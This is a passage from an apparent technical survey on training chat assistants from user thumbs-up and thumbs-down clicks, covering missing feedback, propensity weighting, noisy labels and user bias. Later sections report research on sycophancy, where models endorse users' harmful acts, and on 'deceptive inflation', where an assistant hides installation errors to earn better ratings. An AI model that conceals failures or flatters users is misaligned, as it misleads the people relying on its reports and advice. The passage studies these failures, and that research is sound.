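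| Largest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Error of the raw average | Error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the correction made the estimate worse because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there.

The test conditions also favored the method. Its default guess for satisfied users was a click rate of about 7%, the midpoint of the range that the simulation drew from, and its guess of 2.5 for the ratio was also close. The simulated users clicked on 16.7% of responses, far more than in the live deployments. The researchers also dropped about half of the responses because their prompts didn't fit any topic. The results therefore show that good guesses about click rates can correct the estimate, but not that a developer would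 have good guesses.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting the guesses from the click counts, by provisionally assuming that half of all answers are good. In the example above, this gives click rates of 1.6% for satisfied users and 2% for dissatisfied ones. Putting those rates back into the formula gives a quality of 50%, whatever the counts were. They argue that this isn't circular because the guesses are loose enough to allow for any plausible quality. But loose guesses also make the estimate imprecise. In 50 repeats of the simulation, the 95% interval always contained the true quality but was typically 40 points wide.

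The conversation itself is another possible source of outside knowledge. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes having a language model evaluate the chat transcripts that platforms keep even when the customer leaves no rating. The method allows for bias in the model's evaluations.

### What a model learns from silence

A wrong average rating misleads the people who run a product, but training on the clicks changes the assistant itself. How much damage that does depends on how the developer treats the unrated responses.

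One option is to label every response without feedback as negative, as Han and colleagues did with responses that got no heart. The reward model then learns the probability that a user liked the response *and* reacted to it. Suppose 90% of users like the answer about rice and one in 1,000 of those users leaves a heart, while 60% like a cheerful goodbye and five in 1,000 of those leave a heart. The heart rates are 0.09% and 0.3%, so a perfectly trained classifier scores the goodbye more than three times as high. Meta's hearts did cluster on farewells. Han and colleagues increased the share of hearts in their training data to 10%, which gives the classifier more positive examples to learn from but doesn't change which responses it ranks higher.

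Han and colleagues found that this labelling sometimes led their reward model to penalise appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly when an assistant turns down a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate reward model for safety. The heart model was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

The other option is to drop the silent responses and train only on thumbs up and thumbs down. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click, whatever the response, every score comes out too low, but better responses still score higher than worse ones. The ranking can be wrong when this ratio differs between responses. Suppose a blunt answer satisfies 80% of users and annoys the rest enough to make them five times as likely to click. Only 44% of its clicks are then positive. A vague answer to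 the same question might satisfy only 60%, but if the others are too bored to click more often than the satisfied users, 60% of its clicks are positive. A model trained on these clicks learns to give vague answers, even though the blunt answer satisfies more users.

### Giving rare clicks more weight

Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, had this problem long before chat assistants, although there the bias usually runs the other way. People mostly watch and rate films they like, so bad ratings are the ones that go missing. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted a remedy from survey sampling and medical statistics called propensity weighting. The propensity $P_i$ is the probability that item $i$ gets a rating, and each rating counts $1/P_i$ times:

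$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{\delta_i}{P_i}.$$

$N$ is the number of all items, rated or not, and $\delta_i$ is the quantity the developer wants to average, such as 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. An item enters the sum with probability $P_i$ and is then weighted by $1/P_i$, so on average it contributes exactly $\delta_i$. In the example with 1,000 answers, each of the 8 thumbs up had a 1% chance of appearing and so stands for 100 satisfied users. Together they stand for 800, which gives the correct estimate of 80%. For training, $\delta_i$ is the model's loss on the example, so rare kinds of feedback get more weight.

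Schnabel and colleagues showed that an unweighted average can make the worse of two sets of predictions look better. They made two sets of film predictions from a table of ratings. The first wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. But few one-star ratings were visible, so the unweighted averages came out at 0.011 and 0.173. With the correct propensities, weighting recovered both true errors.

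The method can't correct for users who never click, because they leave no ratings to weight. Its estimates also vary widely when propensities are small. In the example, chance could easily have produced 5 or 11 thumbs up instead of 8, and the estimate would then have been 50% or an impossible 110%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ narrows the range to between 71% and 85% if the thumbs down stay at 10, but introduces a small bias.

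The hardest part is finding the propensities, because they depend on opinions that the silent users never gave. A developer who wrongly believed that dissatisfied users click 2.5% of the time, instead of 5%, would count each thumbs down 40 times instead of 20. With the weights normalised, the estimate would fall from 80% to 67%. Schnabel and colleagues tried two solutions. One uses a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items to estimate how common each opinion is. On a Yahoo dataset of song ratings, about 2,700 such ratings were enough to cut the squared prediction error from 1.89 to 0.99.

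The other way needs no random sample but assumes that recorded facts, such as a customer's age or whether the shop promoted an item, explain who rates what. On coat ratings from a simulated online shop, it lowered the error only from 1.20 to 1.09, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways. The assumption is hard to defend for a chat assistant, where the user's irritation with the answer may be the main reason for the click.

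### When there are no thumbs down to weight

Hearts, shares and copied text create a further difficulty because they provide no negative ratings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects reward models. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, hid the known ratings in three datasets and simulated users who sometimes reacted to a good response but never to a bad one. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings a reward model could explain ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

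On UltraFeedback, a model that treated silence as negative reached 0.146. Basic propensity weighting raised this only to 0.148, and on another dataset, HelpSteer, it did worse than no weighting (0.055 against 0.118). Weighting changes how much each label counts but doesn't correct wrong labels, and the method still labelled many good responses as bad because users had given no feedback on them.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose gives silent responses a partial label instead. It trains one estimator for the probability $q$ that the user liked the response and another for the probability $t$ that the user would react to a response she liked. After a silence, the probability that she liked it is

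$$\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}.$$

If $q$ is 80% and $t$ is 1%, this comes to 79.8%. When people hardly ever react, silence is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction, and the training should treat it that way. The method reached 0.521 on UltraFeedback, against 0.475 for the best existing method tested. The reward models were also used to train assistants to avoid harmful output. One Qwen model scored 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test with this method and 0.84 when silence was treated as negative.

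Their proof that the method removes the bias assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, but the problem of too many unknowns remains, because the data show only how often users react, which is the product of $q$ and $t$. For example, 0.8% of users give a heart if 80% like the answer and 1% of those react, but also if 20% like it and 4% of those react. Users in the simulations also reacted far more often than users of a real product do. The method's advantage over treating silence as negative was largest when few satisfied users reacted, but the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues tested was one in ten.

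## Random errors and disagreement in user judgements

Even if every user rated the answers, some of the ratings would be wrong. A user may click the wrong icon, or skim an answer about leftover rice and miss the warning to throw it away. Other users click the icon they intended but disagree about what makes a good answer. Both problems give the developer a mixture of thumbs up and thumbs down on similar responses, but they need different remedies.

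### The two flip rates

A click can be wrong in two ways, and one may be more common than the other. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a user clicks thumbs down on a response she would approve of with full information and care. Let $\nu$ be the probability that she clicks thumbs up on a response she would reject. If a share $p$ of users would approve after careful thought, the expected share of positive clicks is

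$$\tilde p = (1-\mu)\,p + \nu\,(1-p) = \nu + (1-\mu-\nu)\,p.$$

Suppose 80% of users would approve of one answer about the rice and 60% of another. With $\mu = 10\%$ and $\nu = 20\%$, the first answer gets 76% positive clicks and the second gets 62%. The errors shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 14, a factor of $1-\mu-\nu = 0.7$.

If both error rates equal $e$, the factor is $1-2e$. The number of clicks needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so errors multiply the number of clicks needed by roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 6 at $e = 0.3$. Errors also reduce the information in each click. If half of users would approve, an error-free click carries 1 bit about the user's considered judgement, while a click with a 30% chance of error carries $1 - H(0.3) \approx 0.12$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy.

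| Flip rate $e$ | Share of the gap that remains | Data needed, by the rough rule | Bits per click | Ratings per version to tell 90% from 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× | 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6× | 0.53 | 8,700 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8× | 0.28 | 20,600 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3× | 0.12 | 54,700 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25× | 0.03 | 238,000 |

The last column repeats the earlier calculation for two versions of an assistant. Its values grow faster than the rough rule implies because flips also move the share of positive clicks from about 90% towards 50%, where clicks vary the most.

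In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) reached the same rule for training on comparisons. They proved that the error of a simplified policy is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Keeping that limit constant as $e$ rises takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons as when $e = 0$.

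### Slower learning, same winner

As long as $\mu$ and $\nu$ add up to less than 1, a higher $p$ means a higher $\tilde p$. If both rates are also the same for every response, the better response still has the higher $\tilde p$, and enough clicks will show which one it is.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for reinforcement learning. They analysed GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives a bad answer. In their simplified model of training, it changes at the rate

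$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{1-\mu-\nu}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only the factor $1-\mu-\nu$ can change sign, so it determines the direction. If it is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy improved or declined as the formula predicts.

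But the delay can be long. The formula implies that ten times as much training eventually cuts the remaining bad answers to a hundredth if the rewards are perfect, but only to a tenth if even a few good answers are marked as bad.

Real training runs stop long before the theoretical limit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much wrong rewards hurt a model over a fixed amount of training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and flipped the test results for a random share of the groups of answers. The model's score on 90 other problems was 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training on clean rewards. With flip rates up to 20%, the score stayed within one point of the clean result, and at 30% it fell about two points short. The margins of error are wider than one point, so small losses may have gone unnoticed. The damage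 was clear at 40%, where the model at its best passed all three tests on 75.6% of attempts, compared with 81.4% after clean training.

In those runs, each flip reversed the results of every answer in a group, whereas users' errors are more likely to affect one answer at a time. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of 10% of answers independently, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they flipped whole groups at the same rate. This difference is uncertain because they ran the independent version only twice. They also made a new random choice of which results to flip each time a problem came up again, so errors on the same problem could cancel out. But a user's wrong click stays in the dataset, and a model that goes through the data several times learns from the same mistake each time.

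Reward models trained on a fixed dataset also tolerate a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones. Since a random label is right about half the time, this is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. When all the labels were random, it was 53.2%, close to guessing.

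### When some answers attract more errors

These results depend on the flip rates being the same for all responses. Suppose the first rice answer, which 80% of users would approve of on careful reading, is long and the second, which 60% would approve of, is short. Hurried readers often miss the important line in the long answer, so 40% of the users who should approve of it click thumbs down. All the other flip rates are 20%. The long answer then gets 52% positive clicks and the short one 56%, so the worse answer scores higher. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct this error and only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

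*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' follow-up messages, found that users often respond negatively even when a language model is right to refuse a request. Correcting the labels for these refusals changed only a small part of the data but clearly improved the reward model's performance on safety tests.

A similar problem appears across types of task. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in a live product, found that the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict clicks by recognising the task instead of judging the response. This shortcut doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same request if they all get the same bonus, but it means that training does less to teach the model what separates a good answer from a bad one. The reward models also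 relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, so a good answer could get a low score because of a bad one before it.

Errors that depend on the response can do far more damage than random ones. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a language model that read each program and guessed which tests it would pass. When this judge had 30 billion parameters, the best score during training was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704. The smaller judge may simply have made more mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the number of errors and how much from their pattern. Each result also comes from a single run.

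### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rates can correct for them during training. The standard method comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which shows how to build a loss that, averaged over the random label errors, equals the loss on the correct labels.

Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss on a response if its label is positive and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is negative. The aim is to find corrected losses $c_1$ and $c_0$ whose average over possible flips equals the loss for the user's true judgement. A user who would approve clicks thumbs up with probability $1-\mu$, and one who would disapprove does so with probability $\nu$. This gives two equations:

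$$\ell_1 = (1-\mu)\,c_1 + \mu\,c_0, \qquad \ell_0 = \nu\,c_1 + (1-\nu)\,c_0.$$

Solving them gives

$$c_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad c_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

In the earlier example of a classifier that predicts 0.8, the losses were 0.22 for a thumbs up and 1.61 for a thumbs down. With both flip rates at 30%, the corrected losses are −0.82 and 2.65. If the user truly approves, the corrected loss averages $0.7 \times (-0.82) + 0.3 \times 2.65 \approx 0.22$, which is the original loss for the correct label, a thumbs up.

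The correction removes the bias but can't recover the lost information. The two possible losses are now 3.47 apart instead of 1.39, so each click changes the model more, and 30% of the time the change is still in the wrong direction. Noise can therefore still reduce accuracy sharply when data are scarce. In Natarajan and colleagues' test on a dataset of 270 heart patients, a classifier trained with the corrected loss reached 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped.

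Chowdhury and colleagues adapted the same correction to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. The corrected version outperformed ordinary DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They assume that every comparison has the same chance of being flipped, and in practice the developer has to find this rate by trying several values.

If the flip rates are the same for all responses, the noisy labels are enough to estimate them. The share of positive clicks $\tilde p$ always lies between $\nu$ and $1-\mu$. It equals $\nu$ for a response that nobody would approve of on reflection, and $1-\mu$ for one that everybody would approve of. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, used such extreme cases to estimate the flip rates. For a chat assistant, this method requires responses on which all users would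 agree, and it gives the wrong correction if users make more errors on long answers or refusals than on other responses.

### A separate flip rate for each response

Pan and colleagues designed their method, CleanRM, for flip rates that vary between responses. Noisy clicks alone can't reveal such rates. If 60% of the clicks on an answer are positive, that could mean that 60% of users approve of it and nobody misclicks, or that everyone approves and 40% misclick. CleanRM therefore also uses a small set of carefully checked labels, for example from experts or from several people who judge the same response.

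In the first stage, a small network estimates $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ for each prompt and response, written together as $x$. The method uses these estimates to turn each click $r$, which is 1 or 0, into a corrected label

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

With both error rates at 30%, a thumbs up is counted as 1.75 and a thumbs down as −0.75. Neither value makes sense as a single user's rating, but they average 1 when users truly approve and 0 when they don't.

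The network then adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels resemble the checked labels on similar prompts and responses. To measure the resemblance, CleanRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one collection of points to another with the smallest total difference between matched points. Here the difference is small if both the texts and the labels are similar. In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy clicks with the corrected loss above, using a separate pair of flip rates for each response.

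Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known ratings. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the response. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained ($R^2$). A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
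|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 earlier methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response accounted for most of the gain on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and for a little under half on HelpSteer. Assistants trained with these reward models also became safer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test with CleanRM, 0.749 with the best earlier method and 0.665 with no correction.

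Several earlier methods beat CleanRM on mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes. On HelpSteer, for example, the lowest error was 0.076, compared with 0.163 for CleanRM. The simulated errors may also have been easier to correct than real ones. Pan and colleagues set the flip rates from another model's predictions about each response, so the text contained clues to how unreliable its label was. Real users' mistakes depend partly on things the text doesn't show, such as whether the reader was in a hurry.

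A more basic difficulty is that some judgements have no correct label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies to someone who needs support, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They call both reasonable, but treat the choice of sympathy as a possible error if the "true preference" favours practical help. Yet a user who wants sympathy and chooses it hasn't made a mistake. An expert can't check which kind of comfort another person should want in the way she can check whether reheated rice is safe.

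### Strict and lenient users

Users who agree on which answers are better can also rate them differently, because some users are harder to please. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models this case without errors, and with all users ranking the items in the same order. Each item has a score between 0 and 1, each user has a threshold in the same range, and a user rates an item positively if its score is above her threshold.

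Ranking the answers still takes many judgements. If two answers score 0.80 and 0.82, a user with a threshold of 0.5 approves both, and one with a threshold of 0.9 rejects both. Only a user whose threshold lies between the two scores can show which answer is better. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is one user in fifty, and the developer doesn't know in advance which users those are.

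Villemaud and colleagues proved that ranking $n$ items nearly perfectly from yes-or-no feedback takes a number of users proportional to $n^2$. Comparisons would need only about $n\log n$ answers, because any user can say which of two items is better. Ignoring constant factors, ranking 1,000 items would take on the order of a million users with yes-or-no feedback, or 10,000 comparisons. A perfect ranking takes an infinite number of users on average, because some pairs of scores are almost identical.

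This kind of disagreement is useful, however, because it makes a finer ranking possible. If everyone had the same threshold, clicks could only divide responses into good and bad, no matter how many people clicked. A developer who removes strict users' ratings as outliers therefore loses information. Ranking responses also takes more clicks when few users have thresholds in the range where most scores fall. If nearly all of an assistant's answers satisfy the typical user, the developer has to rely on a few demanding users to learn which answers are best.

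The model makes the developer's task easier than it is in practice by assuming that each user can rate many items. Chat users usually judge one answer to their own question, which makes it much harder to tell whether a negative rating comes from a strict user or a bad answer.

### What an average hides

Users often don't even agree on how to rank answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's feedback but is missing from the data, such as their income, their mood or the standard they apply.

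Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose high-income students make up 80% of users and including this information makes each of them 1 unit worse off, while each low-income student gains 10 units. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units, but four out of five users vote against including it, so training on their feedback teaches the assistant to leave it out.

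Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. A slight preference and a desperate one count equally. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings do agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, much as equal flip rates leave the winner unchanged.

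The proofs concern comparisons, but an approval rate also ignores how strongly users feel. A developer who simply gave strong feelings more weight might end up catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

One proposed reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people may be judging by different standards. Researchers tested the model on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers. Scoring each response by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell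 only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Such conflicts are harder to detect in clicks. If 50% of the clicks on a response are positive, half of the users may love it and half may hate it, or every user may be undecided and click almost at random. The variance of a yes-or-no signal is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive clicks, so it adds no information to the average. Repeated clicks from the same people could distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic, for example, doesn't link a user's ratings across conversations.

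### Star ratings of translations at eBay

An early attempt to train a language system on real users' ratings shows how little useful information can remain when judgements contain random errors and disagreement. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from the shopping site eBay, where visitors could give one to five stars to the Spanish translation of an English product title. The dataset had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

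Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of these translations again, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with those of the users (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). One translated list of bean varieties averaged 1 star from users and 4.66 from the annotators. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so users weren't the only source of the problem. In a second test, other annotators judged only whether they agreed with a user's rating. They agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly accepting the high ones and rejecting the low ones.

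Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't tell whether users were rating the translation, the picture, the product or their experience with the purchase. Some clicks in any such dataset may also be malicious.

Training on the star ratings didn't help. The original system scored 28.38 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. After training with the ratings as rewards, it scored 28.19, the same as when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Training only on translations with five stars raised the score to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, so the system had benefited from training on eBay product titles, whatever their ratings.

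Shoppers' searches and clicks on the same site worked better as feedback. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a product, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the translated title that matched her search. The translations then contained 68% of the search words, compared with 63% for the best system trained without these rewards, although the BLEU score hardly changed. The shoppers were looking for a product rather than grading a translation, and their searches showed which words they would have used.

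## Why users approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them

The visitors who rated eBay's translations had no reason to prefer a bad one, but people who ask whether leftover rice is safe want the answer to be yes so they can eat it. Most of them can't tell whether a reassuring answer is true, and they rate it before they could get ill. Their mistakes therefore tend to favour reassuring answers.

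### When few users can check

Suppose the assistant can give one of two answers about the rice. One says that thorough reheating makes it safe, which is welcome but wrong. The other says to throw it away. A share $v$ of users can check, because they know about food safety or look it up, and they always approve of the right answer and reject the wrong one. The rest go by their impression. Say they approve of the welcome wrong answer 90% of the time and of the unwelcome right one 50% of the time. The approval rates are then

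$$A_{\text{wrong}} = 0.9\,(1-v), \qquad A_{\text{right}} = v + 0.5\,(1-v).$$

| Users who can check | Approval of the wrong answer | Approval of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 55% |
| 20% | 72% | 60% |
| 29% | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 45% | 75% |

If one user in five can check, the wrong answer's approval rate is 12 points higher than the right answer's. The right answer gets more approval only when $v$, the share of users who can check, exceeds $0.4/1.4 \approx 0.29$. In general, if users who can't check favour the wrong answer by a gap $g$, the threshold is $g/(1+g)$. For a gap of 10 points, the threshold is about 0.09.

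The flip rates from the previous section describe the same result. With full information, every user in this example would approve of the right answer and reject the wrong one. At $v = 0.2$, 40% of the clicks on the right answer are therefore wrong ($\mu$), and so are 72% of those on the wrong answer ($\nu$). This makes the factor $1-\mu-\nu$ equal to −0.12, and in the training formula of Rad and colleagues, bad answers take over when this factor is negative. By the usual test, about 240 ratings of each answer would be enough to conclude, mistakenly, that the wrong one is better.

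The percentages are invented, and the model makes a generous assumption about the users who can check. If they resent the right answer enough to approve of it only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to a third. The share $v$ also depends heavily on the question. A programmer can run the code she asked for and see if it works, but someone who asks about a rash or a tenancy contract usually does so because she doesn't know the answer.

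### When the assistant sees more than the user

Users find it harder to check an assistant's work when it searches the web or runs commands, because they don't see all of what it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT's users can click thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages the assistant read. They worked out how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback.

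Standard theory assumes that a person judges a complete sequence of events $s$ by its true value $G(s)$. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the person sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about which sequence $s'$ produced it. She judges the expected value under that belief, so training learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

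In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −10 if the assistant hides it, because the user then loses hours finding out what happened. Not trying is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she rates the result at −2. The hidden failure therefore looks 3 points better to her than a visible one, although it is 5 points worse. She would rate it lower than a visible failure only if she put the chance of concealment above one half.

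Lang and colleagues split such misjudgements into overestimation, $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and underestimation, $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. In the example, $E^+$ is 8. They then name two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the user, and she overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the user underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower, because it gives up something useful to make its work visible.

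An example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers because there is no time left to plan the next steps.

They proved that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, training produces at least one of these faults. Let $J_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy's average value as the user sees it and $J$ its true average value. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

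The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, observations determined entirely by events, and a user with mistaken beliefs. If she knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and hiding errors would gain nothing. A developer who knows what users believe can partly correct for their mistakes. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it three times, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's choices contained no information about how she valued the two. For a chat product with millions of users, nobody knows what those users believe.

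### How much people like agreement

In the checking model, the welcome answer had a 40-point advantage among users who can't check. Measurements of real judgements suggest the average advantage is much smaller, though nearly all these measurements come from comparisons rather than clicks.

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But no single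 feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and preference models would choose a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. Both usually preferred the correction, but not always. Selecting more strongly for responses that scored well under the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The selected responses were less truthful than those chosen with the same preference model when the prompt included a user's explicit request for the truth.

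In the checking model, with a gap of six points, the right answer would get more approval once about 6% of users could check. This comparison is loose because the six points come from pairs of responses. Still, it suggests that a general preference for agreement, at its average strength, would push training toward wrong answers only on questions that almost nobody can check.

The average may hide stronger effects, and it also counts cases where an assistant should agree because the user is right, such as when someone says that rice can carry bacteria that survive cooking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, separated valid claims from invalid ones. The researchers had a language model label whether each user's claim was valid and rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.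 The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Annotators playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
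| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because the preference for agreeable responses is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

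The table is less reassuring for binary user feedback. Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like it, since its judges are users who vote for the response they like. Their largest gap in the table is on moral claims that the assistant should have challenged. When the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the overall gap in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the judges' role matters. Voters on a public site may pick what pleases them, while the instructions for Community Alignment may lead annotators to think harder about values. Arena voters could also compare the flattering response with a second one. Users who rate a single answer have no such hint that it left something out, so their bias could well be larger.

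Agreement with valid claims can also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when training data contain many such claims, a model may be rewarded for agreeing with good reason and still learn that agreeing with users is rewarded in general.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People who ask moral and personal questions strongly want support, and the assistant can check very little of what they say because it hears only their side. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied such questions in a *Science* paper, summarised in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). They gave 11 language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three kinds of prompt: requests for general advice, 2,000 prompts based on Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, and thousands of statements describing harmful and sometimes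 illegal acts.

On the first two kinds, the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. They endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time. In an example from The Decoder, a user had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

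Cheng and colleagues recruited more than 2,400 participants to talk with sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants, either about a prepared dilemma from the forum or about a conflict of their own. Participants found the sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person.

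Participants rated the two kinds of assistant as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. The wording may explain why. According to Stanford, the models seldom said outright that a user was right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

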